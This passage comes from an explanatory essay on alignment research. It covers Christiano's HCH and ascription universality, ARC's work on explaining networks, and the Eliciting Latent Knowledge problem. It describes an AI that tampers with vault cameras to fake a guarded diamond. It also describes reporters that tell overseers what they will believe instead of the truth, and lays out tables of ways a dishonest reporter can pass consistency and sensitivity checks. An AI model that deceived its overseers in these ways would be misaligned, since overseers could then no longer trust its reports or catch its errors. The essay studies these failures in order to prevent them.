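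The advice can be about as long as a description of C, so the possible strings include C itself and any explanation of similar length. No real search could go through them all, because there are about 10^301 strings of just 1,000 bits, and describing a modern network takes far more bits than that. As with max-HCH, Christiano aims for HCH with advice and a budget of kn to dominate HCH with a budget of n and no advice.

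Both candidates are dangerous because the search will find whatever scores highest, including text that scores well by misleading its readers. If one string in 10^301 would convince the engineer that a dangerous processor is safe, and that string scores higher than any honest advice, the search will return it. Debate at least gives an opponent a reason to criticize the string, while the Info procedure has to detect the problem during scoring.

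For all the idealized candidates, including debate, Christiano would limit what each person sees. But he thinks further security measures might be necessary, because a team can behave badly in unusual situations even if each member sees only ordinary inputs.

### Harmful reasoning inside the tree

Harmful text could also arise inside HCH without any outside search. If each person asks ten subquestions, a tree with 100 levels below the first person contains more than 10^100 people. They pass text down the tree in questions and back up in answers. Some text may be persuasive enough that readers copy it into their own questions and answers, whether or not it is true or useful, and such text will spread. Christiano expects that this process, *memetic selection*, could occur in any sufficiently large group and produce systems that we could describe as having beliefs. Such a system might also behave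 as though it had aims that nobody in the tree shares.

To guard against this, Christiano proposes a *Filter*, which uses HCH to check HCH's own work. It works together with a modified tree called filtered-HCH:

1. Filtered-HCH works out an answer in the usual way, sending its subquestions to smaller copies of filtered-HCH.
2. The Filter receives a transcript of all the questions, subquestions and answers. It asks filtered-HCH for the most useful way to find out whether the transcript is problematic.
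3. The Filter then asks filtered-HCH whether, in light of this, the transcript is problematic.
4. The Filter repeats the check three times and takes a majority vote. If the vote goes against the transcript, filtered-HCH returns a special symbol instead of an answer.

In ordinary HCH, people trust the answers they receive. The people who carry out the check instead treat the transcript as possibly hostile, so they can examine a persuasive argument without having to act on it. A majority vote works well here because "Is this problematic?" has only two answers. If three people each wrote an essay about a processor, the essays would be unlikely to match, so none would have a majority.

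*Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) presents the Filter more broadly, as a method of risk analysis for the outputs of powerful AI systems. In its example story, a trusted HCH team proposes turning everyone's skin blue because this scores extremely well on the team's measures of social welfare. A human council approves the plan, with terrible results. In a second version, the Filter looks for evidence missing from the team's measures, such as health data and what people have written about their bodies, and the team stops. The team isn't malicious, so the Filter may be useful against honest mistakes too. But the proposal doesn't specify what makes a way of checking "useful" or a transcript "problematic", and working that out is most of the task.

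A check needs a larger budget than the computation it examines, and a larger tree has more places where something can go wrong. Suppose a computation with a budget of n goes wrong with probability ε = 0.0001, and a check needs ten times the budget, so k = 10. If the risk grows in proportion to the budget, each check fails with probability

kε = 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001.

The majority vote fails if at least two of the three checks fail. If the checks fail independently, the probability of this is

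3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

So even if every transcript were harmful, the Filter would let through only about three in a million.

Most of this improvement comes from assuming that the checks fail independently, which is hard to defend. All three checks use the same transcript, and the people who carry them out reason in the same way. Text that persuaded the people in the original tree may also persuade the people checking it. Suppose that one harmful transcript in 1,000 causes every check to fail and the others cause none to fail. Each check still fails with probability 0.001, but all three fail together, so the majority vote also fails with probability 0.001. This is more than 300 times the figure under independence. If a particular transcript causes each check to fail with probability 0.9, voting makes failure more likely, because the majority will be wrong about 97% of the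 time.

Universality is supposed to deal with these cases. If a harmful pattern of text contains information about why it will succeed, a universal filtered-HCH will have that information too and can reject the transcript. The checker has to be better informed than anything that can arise in the smaller tree, which is one reason to want a budget of kn to dominate a budget of n. However, the checker is also a tree of people, so harmful text could arise there too. The Filter can protect filtered-HCH only if filtered-HCH is already reliable enough to run it. Christiano plans to build this reliability up from small trees to larger ones, which requires the smallest trees to be safe without a filter.

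## Reasoning that an answerer may fail to follow

Whether a debate or a tree of people can be better informed than C depends partly on how C reasons. *Towards formalizing universality* tests this mainly on computations that do two things:

1. They search through many programs for one, f, that correctly answers past questions whose answers are known.
2. They use f to answer new questions.

Training a neural network and then running it has roughly this form, with the trained network as f.

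C's beliefs are hard to disregard when its method has a record of success. If the method were strange and untested, we wouldn't expect the beliefs to be accurate, and an answering procedure could disregard them. Suppose instead that C searches for a simple program that labels photographs, and the best one looks for a curve that is common in pictures of dogs. We expect the program to detect the curve correctly in new photographs, even if nobody knows why the curve helps. An answering procedure that can't tell us about the curve lacks information that C has.

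### What the answerer has to recover

Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 mathematical results, many of which came to him in flashes that he credited to his family goddess. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asks whether HCH, in which people break a problem into verbal steps, could match an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. People working this way can check such results, and mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims. But Zhu sees no reason to think that verbal steps could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

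Christiano replied that they don't always have to. A universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If the prover has been right about 500 theorems out of 500, HCH can cite that record and accept the next one. It has to do more only when the intuition also reflects facts that the record can't confirm. For example, if a network has predicted overheating correctly for years, an engineer can rely on its next prediction without knowing how the network makes it. But if the internal state behind that prediction also registers a backdoor, she can't learn this from the record on overheating.

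Sometimes she can extend her trust to claims she can't check. She compares the hypothesis that the process produces true statements with the hypothesis that it does so only where she can check them. Successful checks fit both equally well, so they don't change the relative probability of the two. If the first was a hundred times as probable as the second before the checks, it is still a hundred times as probable after them.

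A commenter worried that the second hypothesis might get a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous for a system that repeatedly relied on such judgments. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and said the second hypothesis would probably be catastrophic only if the process was trying to cause harm, as a malicious world-model would.

### Following a deduction

In the easiest of Christiano's cases, f reasons from axioms. It draws a short series of conclusions from the facts it is given and outputs an answer consistent with them. Its axioms might include the rules of poker and a rule that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying. We can ascribe every intermediate conclusion to C as a belief, so the answerer has to recover the axioms and the steps.

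If HCH can see the past questions, it can follow the deductions and calculate how well the axioms explain the answers. Suppose the rule is that Bob is lying nine times out of ten when his eyes twitch, and HCH initially gives this rule a probability of one in a thousand. The alternative is that twitching means nothing and he lies half the time. If he lied on 18 of 20 twitches, that is about 1,600 times as probable under the rule as under the alternative, and the rule's probability rises to about 61%. After 36 lies in 40 twitches, it is above 99.9%. HCH can then apply the rule to a new hand and reach every conclusion that f reaches.

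This works because HCH trusts the axioms for the same reason we do. An axiom that never affected a past answer gets no support from the record, but then we have no reason to trust it either. The method is harder to apply if the axioms use concepts that have no names in English, because HCH might follow every step and still not know what the conclusions are about.

### From atoms to people

In the second case, f predicts events by simulating them. It sets up a physical situation, applies a model of how matter moves, and reads the answer from the final state. HCH can test this model the same way it tested the axioms, by checking whether the model accounts for past observations.

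If f simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it, the problem is the same as with the simulated city. Christiano assumes here that some reasonable rule ascribes to C beliefs about the two people, but nobody can tell from a list of atoms whether Alice is angry with Bob.

The answerer needs a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that connects low-level facts to high-level ones. For example, a rule might identify a certain group of atoms as Alice and certain vibrations of the air as her speech. HCH could search through many such rules and favor those that explain known facts. If a rule implies that Alice spoke at noon, and a recording confirms it, the rule gains support. HCH can also use general knowledge. For example, a rule that often puts Alice in two places at once is probably wrong.

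Christiano hopes that finding the bridge between atoms and people won't be much harder than finding the physics. The search selected f because it answered high-level questions correctly, so f must already contain part of that bridge. How much it contains depends on the questions. If they were all about when people would leave the room, f needs a way to locate bodies but not to recognize anger, even though the atoms may determine whether Alice is angry. The answerer would have to find the connection between atoms and anger without help from f, and there may be few known facts about anger to test it against.

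### A table with no labels

To study reasoning less familiar than logic or physics, Christiano describes a program that makes forecasts by filling in a matrix, or table of numbers. Each row and column corresponds to a statement, and the entry where they meet represents the probability that both statements are true. An entry on the diagonal is therefore the probability of a single statement. The program uses known facts to restrict the entries, then picks the permitted table with the largest *determinant*, a number calculated from all the entries. Roughly, the determinant is larger when the statements vary more freely. (Christiano's program maximizes the determinant's logarithm, which gives the same table.) The program then outputs the top-left entry as its forecast.

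Here is a small example with three statements about a processor:

- X0: it will overheat.
- X1: its case is sealed. This is known to be true.
- X2: it will run at full speed all day. This has a probability of 0.4, and in a sealed case it guarantees overheating.

Let p be the unknown probability of X0. Since X1 is certain, "X0 and X1" has the same probability as X0. Since X2 implies X0, "X0 and X2" has the same probability as X2. This gives the following table:

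| | X0 | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | p | p | 0.4 |
| X1 | p | 1 | 0.4 |
| X2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Its determinant is

0.4(1 − p)(p − 0.4).

This is zero when p is 0.4 or 1 and largest halfway, at p = 0.7, so the program forecasts a 70% chance of overheating. We could reach the same figure by supposing that the processor certainly overheats at full speed and has an even chance otherwise, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, but the program doesn't represent any such argument.

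Without the labels, and with 0.7 in place of p, the answerer is given nine numbers and a record of how well the top-left one has predicted overheating. It can easily learn to rely on that number, but it also has to discover that the third row is about running at full speed. In a table with thousands of rows, one might be about a backdoor.

One could try to prove that large determinants lead to accurate beliefs, and Christiano says he chose this method partly because a kind of argument for it exists. But he doesn't think a universal reasoner can count on finding the argument. Finding it is a separate problem that may be much harder than finding f, and a version people can understand may be much longer than f. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clean argument in its favor. The answerer must therefore be able to learn from the method's success alone.

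The answerer can begin by trying out labels. With the correct ones, known facts about processors explain the pattern of entries. If it swaps the labels of the first and third rows, running at full speed has a probability of 0.7, but running at full speed and overheating has a probability of 0.4. The answerer can reject this swap because running at full speed guarantees overheating, so the two probabilities should be equal.

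Some wrong labels will pass. If "the computer stands next to a radiator" also had a probability of 0.4 and guaranteed overheating, it would fit the third row. The answerer could catch such errors by comparing tables for many processors, because the two statements won't always have the same probability. The problem remains when statements nearly always go together in the past data and stop doing so only in new situations.

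Even a label that fits doesn't show that the number in its row is accurate. Christiano compares two explanations of the method's success:

- (a) If you restrict the table according to these labels and maximize the determinant, you get a table that makes good predictions.
- (b) Under these labels, tables with larger determinants tend to describe the real world.

Under explanation (b), the restrictions match what we know because the rows really are about those statements, and the predictions succeed because the chosen table tends to be true. Without (b), the answerer needs one claim to connect the restrictions with the world and a separate claim that the predictions are good.

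Suppose the answerer halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit needed to state it. If the two separate claims take 30 bits each and (b) takes 40, then (b) starts out about a million times as probable as the two claims together. If (b) takes 65 bits, it starts out 32 times less probable, and the answerer trusts the top-left number without trusting the rest of the table. These figures are invented. I have no better ones, and neither does Christiano, who calls the discussion "pretty speculative" and says he lacks a formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply here. He hopes that (b) is simpler in exactly the cases where we would, on reflection, believe the table.

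### A program that designs another program

In the first three cases, we trust f because of its record. In the last case, f designs a new program, g, and C starts using g with little or no testing. Similarly, a programmer who writes a theorem prover that outputs only proofs accepted by a proof checker will trust it after a few tests, because she knows why it should work.

HCH can't use g's track record to infer that g is reliable, because g has none. But we trust g because we trust f, and the information in f gives reasons to expect that g will work. If HCH is better informed than f, it will know those reasons too. It can then treat g as a new computation to question, starting from its own knowledge and the information in f.

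Christiano is more optimistic about this case than about programs that "just work", though it shares their difficulties. If f found g by running a search of its own, the only evidence for trusting g may be that it did well in the search, and HCH must again work out what unlabeled rows mean. HCH also can't learn more about g from f than f knows. In 2026, Christiano made the similar point that an AI system that builds another will itself be uncertain whether the new system is aligned.

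### What the bridge costs

This optimism assumes that the answerer can find the bridge with little more computation than it took to find f. A commenter on Zhu's post doubted this. To match the theorem prover, HCH might have to reverse-engineer it, which could mean untangling a convoluted algorithm and developing new mathematical theory to explain it. The commenter thought the necessary budget could easily grow faster than linearly with the size of C. If it grew with the square, a computation of a million steps would need a trillion steps of oversight, whereas Christiano hopes for a constant multiple. Another commenter suggested rejecting any computation that HCH can't understand within its budget, but that has the same drawback as rejecting every action the overseer doesn't understand.

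The best argument on Christiano's side comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he now directs. ARC wants to explain why networks behave as they do, which involves much the same search as the answerer's. Suppose one of a network's activations tracks whether a person is standing in front of a camera. Finding that activation is the hard part of explaining why the network predicts images of faces, and the answerer also needs to find it to talk about the person.

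Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the network it explains. If so, finding the explanation by random search takes no longer than finding the network the same way. Real training improves a network in small steps, so the argument also requires that whenever training changes the network a little, a change of similar size is enough to update the explanation.

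ARC then gives a counterexample to its own premise. In the Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but the explanation for some regularity on the grid might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. Searching every 250-bit pattern takes about 10^15 times as long as searching every 200-bit set of rules.

A different search can still succeed. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a noticeable regularity only if they often arise by chance. Someone who uses as much computation looking at random cells as the model uses simulating them will therefore find gliders too. ARC's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding *and running* the model. ARC has not proved this, but it knew of no clear counterexample when it published the argument.

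A case from number theory comes close. The Fermat test for whether n is prime raises a smaller number a to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and so do a few composites called Carmichael numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a hypothetical search that has found this test and nothing better. If we then ask for a large number that passes and has another property that is rare among primes, we may get a Carmichael number. The answerer must determine whether the number passed because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number.

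The Miller–Rabin test can tell them apart. Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only remainders of 1 and 560 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 is composite. But Miller–Rabin is more complex than the Fermat test, and there is no obvious mechanical way to turn the Fermat test into this better one. People knew the Fermat test for many years before they had anything like Miller–Rabin. An answerer could similarly have f but no feasible way to learn why f succeeded.

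Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough for his purposes. He wanted to use it to rule out *sensor tampering*, in which an AI makes cameras show a good outcome that hasn't happened. He knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms pass every known efficient test for telling them apart, but he considered this weak evidence for such a sweeping claim.

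If no efficient method can tell real safety from a faked picture of it, then a rule that ascribed knowledge of the difference to C would have to work out the difference itself. C therefore doesn't "know" about the tampering, so an answerer can miss it and still count as universal. That wouldn't make the engineer any safer, and ARC also says we should try to prevent the failure whatever we call it.

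### Does every good heuristic have an explanation?

Searching for a bridge is pointless if none exists. In his exposition of Christiano's post, Shimi says that the argument relies on a conjecture, which Shimi believes, that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. Christiano's doubts about clean arguments seem to contradict this conjecture, but he doesn't need an argument that f had to work, only a manageable account of what its parts represent, supported by its record.

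Mathematicians rely on a related idea, which Timothy Gowers calls the *no-coincidence principle*: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but if 3 made up 11%, most mathematicians would expect a reason.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about circuits. Take a reversible circuit, one in which different inputs always give different outputs, that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, the probability of this would be about

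(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about a thousand of them to produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none does is about 1 in 10^445, so a circuit with this property almost certainly has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

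ARC conjectures that a single fast checking program can recognize all such structures. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a reasonably short string of advice that makes the program accept, but no string does so for 99% of random circuits. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim about which facts have short proofs. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

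The explanations that ARC has in mind are weaker than proofs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study estimates that start from a default and remain open to revision. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, the default is

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y].

If two faults have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, we estimate a probability of 0.02 that both occur, and we raise that estimate if we learn that they have a common cause. Explaining a surprising fact then means pointing out the relationships that make it unsurprising.

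Even mathematics has awkward cases, such as the Hadamard conjecture that certain square grids of 1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and didn't find one.

Christiano now separates the two assumptions. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers it "very likely to be true" that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. His main evidence is that mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising facts and reliably explained them. Networks are a harder test, because gradient descent finds behavior far more complex than anything people find by hand. For instance, researchers can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math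 problem but can't predict the rate by analyzing its parameters.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had some success with simpler networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates a basic network's average output from its parameters, more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. The algorithm's accuracy is averaged over many settings of the parameters, so it could still be badly wrong about a particular trained network, which is what an overseer needs to ask about.

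ARC's success would not be enough to answer the engineer either. ARC doesn't require its explanations to be understandable to humans, and plans to use them in automatic safety checks, such as estimating the risk of rare failures. The engineer might get a correct explanation as large as the network and still not have a sentence about the backdoor.

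## Can training pick out the honest answering procedure?

A developer could train another component to answer questions about a network instead of trying to explain the network. This component, a *reporter*, reads the network's internal state and replies in English. People can check its answers to some questions, so the developer trains it on those and hopes it will answer the rest in the same way.

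Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask whether any training method can make a reporter tell people what the network knows. The problem is usually called ELK. A solution would be an answering procedure in Christiano's practical sense, with one recipe producing a different reporter for each network. It wouldn't have to meet the full standard of ascription universality, because a reporter fails only if it gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question about the world when the network knows better. Christiano and colleagues leave borderline cases aside and don't formally define "knows". They also want a network with a reporter to take only slightly more computation than the network alone.

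### The guarded diamond

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI contains a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions predicted to produce such videos.

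Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The predicted video looks good in both cases. But the predictor could foresee what a hacked camera would show only if its calculations somehow reflected the hacking. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

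To train a reporter, people let a much weaker AI run the vault so that they can tell what happened in every case. This AI may try to tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People answer questions about each case, and the reporter learns to give the same answers.

At least two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor's internal state represents. The *human simulator* answers according to what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. Here is how they would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

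| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | A diamond | No | Yes |

The first two cases can appear in the training data with correct labels because people can check them. The third can't, at least if the hacking is good enough, because people would label it "yes". So the reporters give different answers only where nobody can correct them. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator has an advantage, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't.

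Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that uses a *Bayes net*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. A person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the person's value that matches. The human simulator uses only the videos and the actions, and reasons about them as a person would.

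Real networks are messier than this, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however a network reasons. They therefore reject a proposal if they find one coherent case in which it fails, even an improbable one. Their counterexamples show that a method could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

### Harder training cases

Perhaps the training data could include cases that fool an observer but whose true answer someone else knows. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault and try to deceive the observer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. If the operator provides the labels, a reporter that copies the observer will get this case wrong.

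However, a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator in training, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but then the reporter could simulate these better-informed people. This would be harmless if people eventually learned everything the predictor knows, but Christiano and colleagues think that might take far more computation than training the predictor did. They give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does might take much more computation.

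People could also try to adopt the predictor's model of the world. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond", so they would still need someone to translate the model.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another attempt to improve the data. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for solutions to ELK, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Some entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), so that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might instead learn to imitate a later evaluator in the series, who is more careful than anyone in the training data but can still be fooled.

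### Making honesty the cheaper option

If no set of labels separates the two reporters, the developer can try to favor the honest one in some other way. A *regularizer* is a penalty that training adds to the reporter's errors:

total loss = errors on checked questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters answer the checked questions correctly, so training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty.

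The obvious way to favor the direct translator is to penalize complexity. It seems to need only one simple rule for every question, which is to translate the predictor's latent knowledge into English. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, for example, so the reporter only has to look up the location and state it. The human simulator needs a description of everything people believe about the world and how they reason, so we might expect the direct translator to be much shorter.

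But the length of the human simulator depends only on the people it simulates, while the length of the translator depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human concepts. Suppose the human simulator takes a million parameters, and the translator takes one parameter for every hundred variables in the predictor. If the predictor has ten million variables, the translator takes 100,000 parameters and training favors it. If the predictor has a billion variables, the translator takes ten million parameters and training favors the human simulator. These numbers are invented, but translation might well become harder as the predictor improves. A predictor that represents the world as solid objects needs only a short rule for counting the people in a room. The rule gets longer if the predictor represents molecules instead, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields.

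Training a separate reporter for each kind of question doesn't solve this. We would no longer have a single reporter that answers every question, and for a large enough predictor, translating the answer to even one question could take more parameters than simulating a person.

A penalty on *computation time* has a better chance of working. To answer a single question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's work. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, reading each one even once takes a long time. The translator then keeps its advantage only if simulating a person also gets slower as the problems get harder, which requires training cases that involve difficult reasoning the predictor has already done. A coded message that neither the person nor the predictor can decode, for example, wouldn't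 help, because it gives neither reporter an advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of training cases would make this penalty work.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers when the predictor computes each fact. The predictor has to work out that the thief takes the diamond before it can predict everything the camera will show afterwards. Suppose the thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture later rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the picture will rip, because that determines what people will believe. The developer could therefore penalize a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late.

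This fails if the thief is more careful. He first tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever discover a theft, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that answers as soon as *either* fact is settled will therefore say "yes" before the direct translator can answer.

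### Sensitivity and the random seed

In the table, the human simulator answered "yes" both when the diamond was safe and when a thief had hacked the camera, because the video was the same in both cases. Several entrants in ARC's contest suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the video stays the same.

The human simulator can earn this reward without becoming honest. A person who sees a diamond on the screen is still uncertain about many things, such as what is happening outside the room. The reporter can treat the predictor's internal state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that a program uses to make random choices. It then uses the seed to pick one of the situations the person considers possible and answers as if that situation were real.

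Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated questions about things off camera, and a person would consider yes and no equally likely for each. For two different internal states that predict the same video, this reporter's random answers will differ on about 500 questions. If the two situations differ in only 20 of these respects, the direct translator will change only 20 answers, so it earns less of the reward. The random answers are very sensitive to the predictor's state but contain no useful information about the vault.

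The better proposals required the answers to be useful. For instance, the developer could give the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter if they help that AI guess the predictor's activations. A simple random choice of answers may not help much, because recovering the activations from it could take too much computation. But the reporter can use its answers as a code. If nobody can check the far side of the moon, its answers to a hundred questions about it can carry a hundred bits about the activations. The developer can ban questions about the moon, but if tampering is plausible, there will be many uncertain facts about the vault too. The reporter could even use its answer about tampering as part of the code.

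### Can consistency rule out the human simulator?

People who can't check an answer directly may still notice that several answers don't fit together. Suppose they ask about many pairs of nearly identical break-ins, where the tampering is visible in only one of each pair. A human simulator reports tampering only when it is visible. Each answer is believable on its own, but it is suspicious that the answers always depend on visibility. A regularizer could therefore penalize inconsistencies across cases.

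The human simulator would then have to find a story that looks right across all the cases people might compare. This could be difficult, and Christiano and colleagues think some consistency check might make honesty the easiest way to pass. But they suspect that some false story will always pass every check, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to find the truth. Putnam's argument gives a similar reason for caution, because a scrambled translation can make the same sentences true. The false story only has to satisfy human checks, so it may not become harder to find as the predictor grows.

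Other regularizers exploit other differences between the two reporters:

| Requirement | Why it might exclude the human simulator | A dishonest reporter that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Work with only one predictor | It needs only the videos, so it works with many predictors | One that checks whether it has the expected predictor, and talks nonsense if not |
| Change answers gradually as the predictor's state changes | Its answer flips when a thief's screen goes up just too fast for the camera to catch | One whose predictor stores facts as sentences, so that adding "not" changes the state slightly but the truth completely |
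| Be useless for predicting people | It contains a model of how people think | A human simulator in scrambled code that nobody can easily adapt |
| Agree with other reporters | Separately trained reporters might agree only on the truth | A human simulator among many others, if training prefers them |

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating. If translation is simpler or faster, an ordinary penalty on complexity or time may be enough to select it. The dispute therefore depends largely on how closely the concepts inside a capable network match our own.

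### A proof that feedback may not be enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and proves a limit on what feedback can achieve. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which represent a situation as variables joined by arrows. Some variables describe the world, some are an agent's decisions, and some are its rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

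The definition of honesty uses two such models. One describes the real world, and the other, written A, represents what the agent believes about it. Let Y be the variable in the question and o the agent's observations. The answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ.

The agent is honest if it reports the value it considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues compare the agent to a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly tell him that a player is offside and he repeats it, his call is honest but false.

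An answer can be honest under this definition and still omit information an overseer needs. If a network assigns a 49% probability to a processor containing a backdoor, "There is no backdoor" is an honest answer, though an engineer would want to know about the 49%. Under Christiano's epistemic dominance, which compares numerical estimates, this omission would be a failure. Friedl and colleagues defined honesty for plain assertions because language models normally answer in this form.

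If an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the true answer, its best guess will provably always be true. Honesty, which means reporting that best guess, then requires the same answers as truthfulness, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. Even when the observations leave some doubt, an agent will be right most often if it reports its best guess.

Training can reward dishonest answers when the evaluator makes predictable mistakes. Suppose an engineer judges whether computer programs are correct, and a model earns 1 point if its answer matches her judgment and 0 otherwise. If she makes random errors on 5% of programs, the model can't predict them, so it does best by telling the truth, which earns 0.95 points on average. But if she overlooks a certain kind of bug nine times out of ten, the model earns an average of 0.9 points by calling programs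 with this bug correct and only 0.1 by reporting it. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes like these, *every* agent that earns the highest possible reward in training is dishonest. They call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a broader term than "human simulator".

The main theorem applies even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training. In that case, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer will think" earn the same reward on every training program. Suppose she would be wrong about some program outside the training data, perhaps one with a very subtle bug. Suppose also that the training method is *indifferent* between agents that earn the maximum reward, meaning that it might produce any of them. Then it might produce the evaluation simulator, which says what the engineer will think.

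The conclusion that training *may* produce a dishonest agent follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. The argument does not establish how likely this is, and it does not apply to a method that favors honest agents for some other reason, as the regularizers are supposed to do. The "impossibility" in the title therefore means only that feedback on an agent's behavior alone cannot guarantee honesty.

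The framework also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so nobody has to identify the diamond in a list of atoms. This makes the proof more worrying in one respect, since honesty isn't guaranteed even when translation is trivial. But it also means we can't use the proof to learn whether translation is harder than simulating a person. Questions can only be about the value of a variable, which excludes questions about causes. The results that connect capability with accurate beliefs hold for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, provided that the best decision depends on the state of the world and the decision affects only the reward.

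### Testing whether honesty carries over

Nobody can label the cases where an AI knows more than any human, but researchers can build a smaller version of the problem. Christiano proposed using a language model trained on a lot of English and French text but few translations between them. The people who then train it to answer questions speak only English. They can check its answers about French grammar against a textbook and its answers about word meanings against a dictionary, so they train it on these two kinds of question. Then they ask it about tone, such as whether the writer of a French sentence is angry or sad.

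The model probably represents tone already, because tone helps it predict the next word. So if it answers badly, it probably hasn't learned to report the tone it represents. Bilingual speakers can mark its answers afterwards.

Christiano guessed that training on only two kinds of question would fail. He was more hopeful about also penalizing clearly unsuitable answers about tone. If someone asks how a writer feels and the model replies that *en colère* means "angry", even a person who knows no French can see that it hasn't answered the question. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. Another researcher put the chance of a negative result above 80%, and warned that training for plausible answers usually produces answers that are plausible but sometimes wrong.

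Even a positive result might not apply to more capable systems. The model's training data probably includes many honest explanations of French by French speakers, but it can't include explanations of things no human knows. Christiano therefore suggested repeating the test on a model that plays a game such as StarCraft and whose training data includes no commentary on the game.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on a similar question in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They retrained each of eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of questions, which gave them 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to make a particular kind of mistake if the name was Bob. On the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first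 digit is one too high, such as 23 + 41 = 74.

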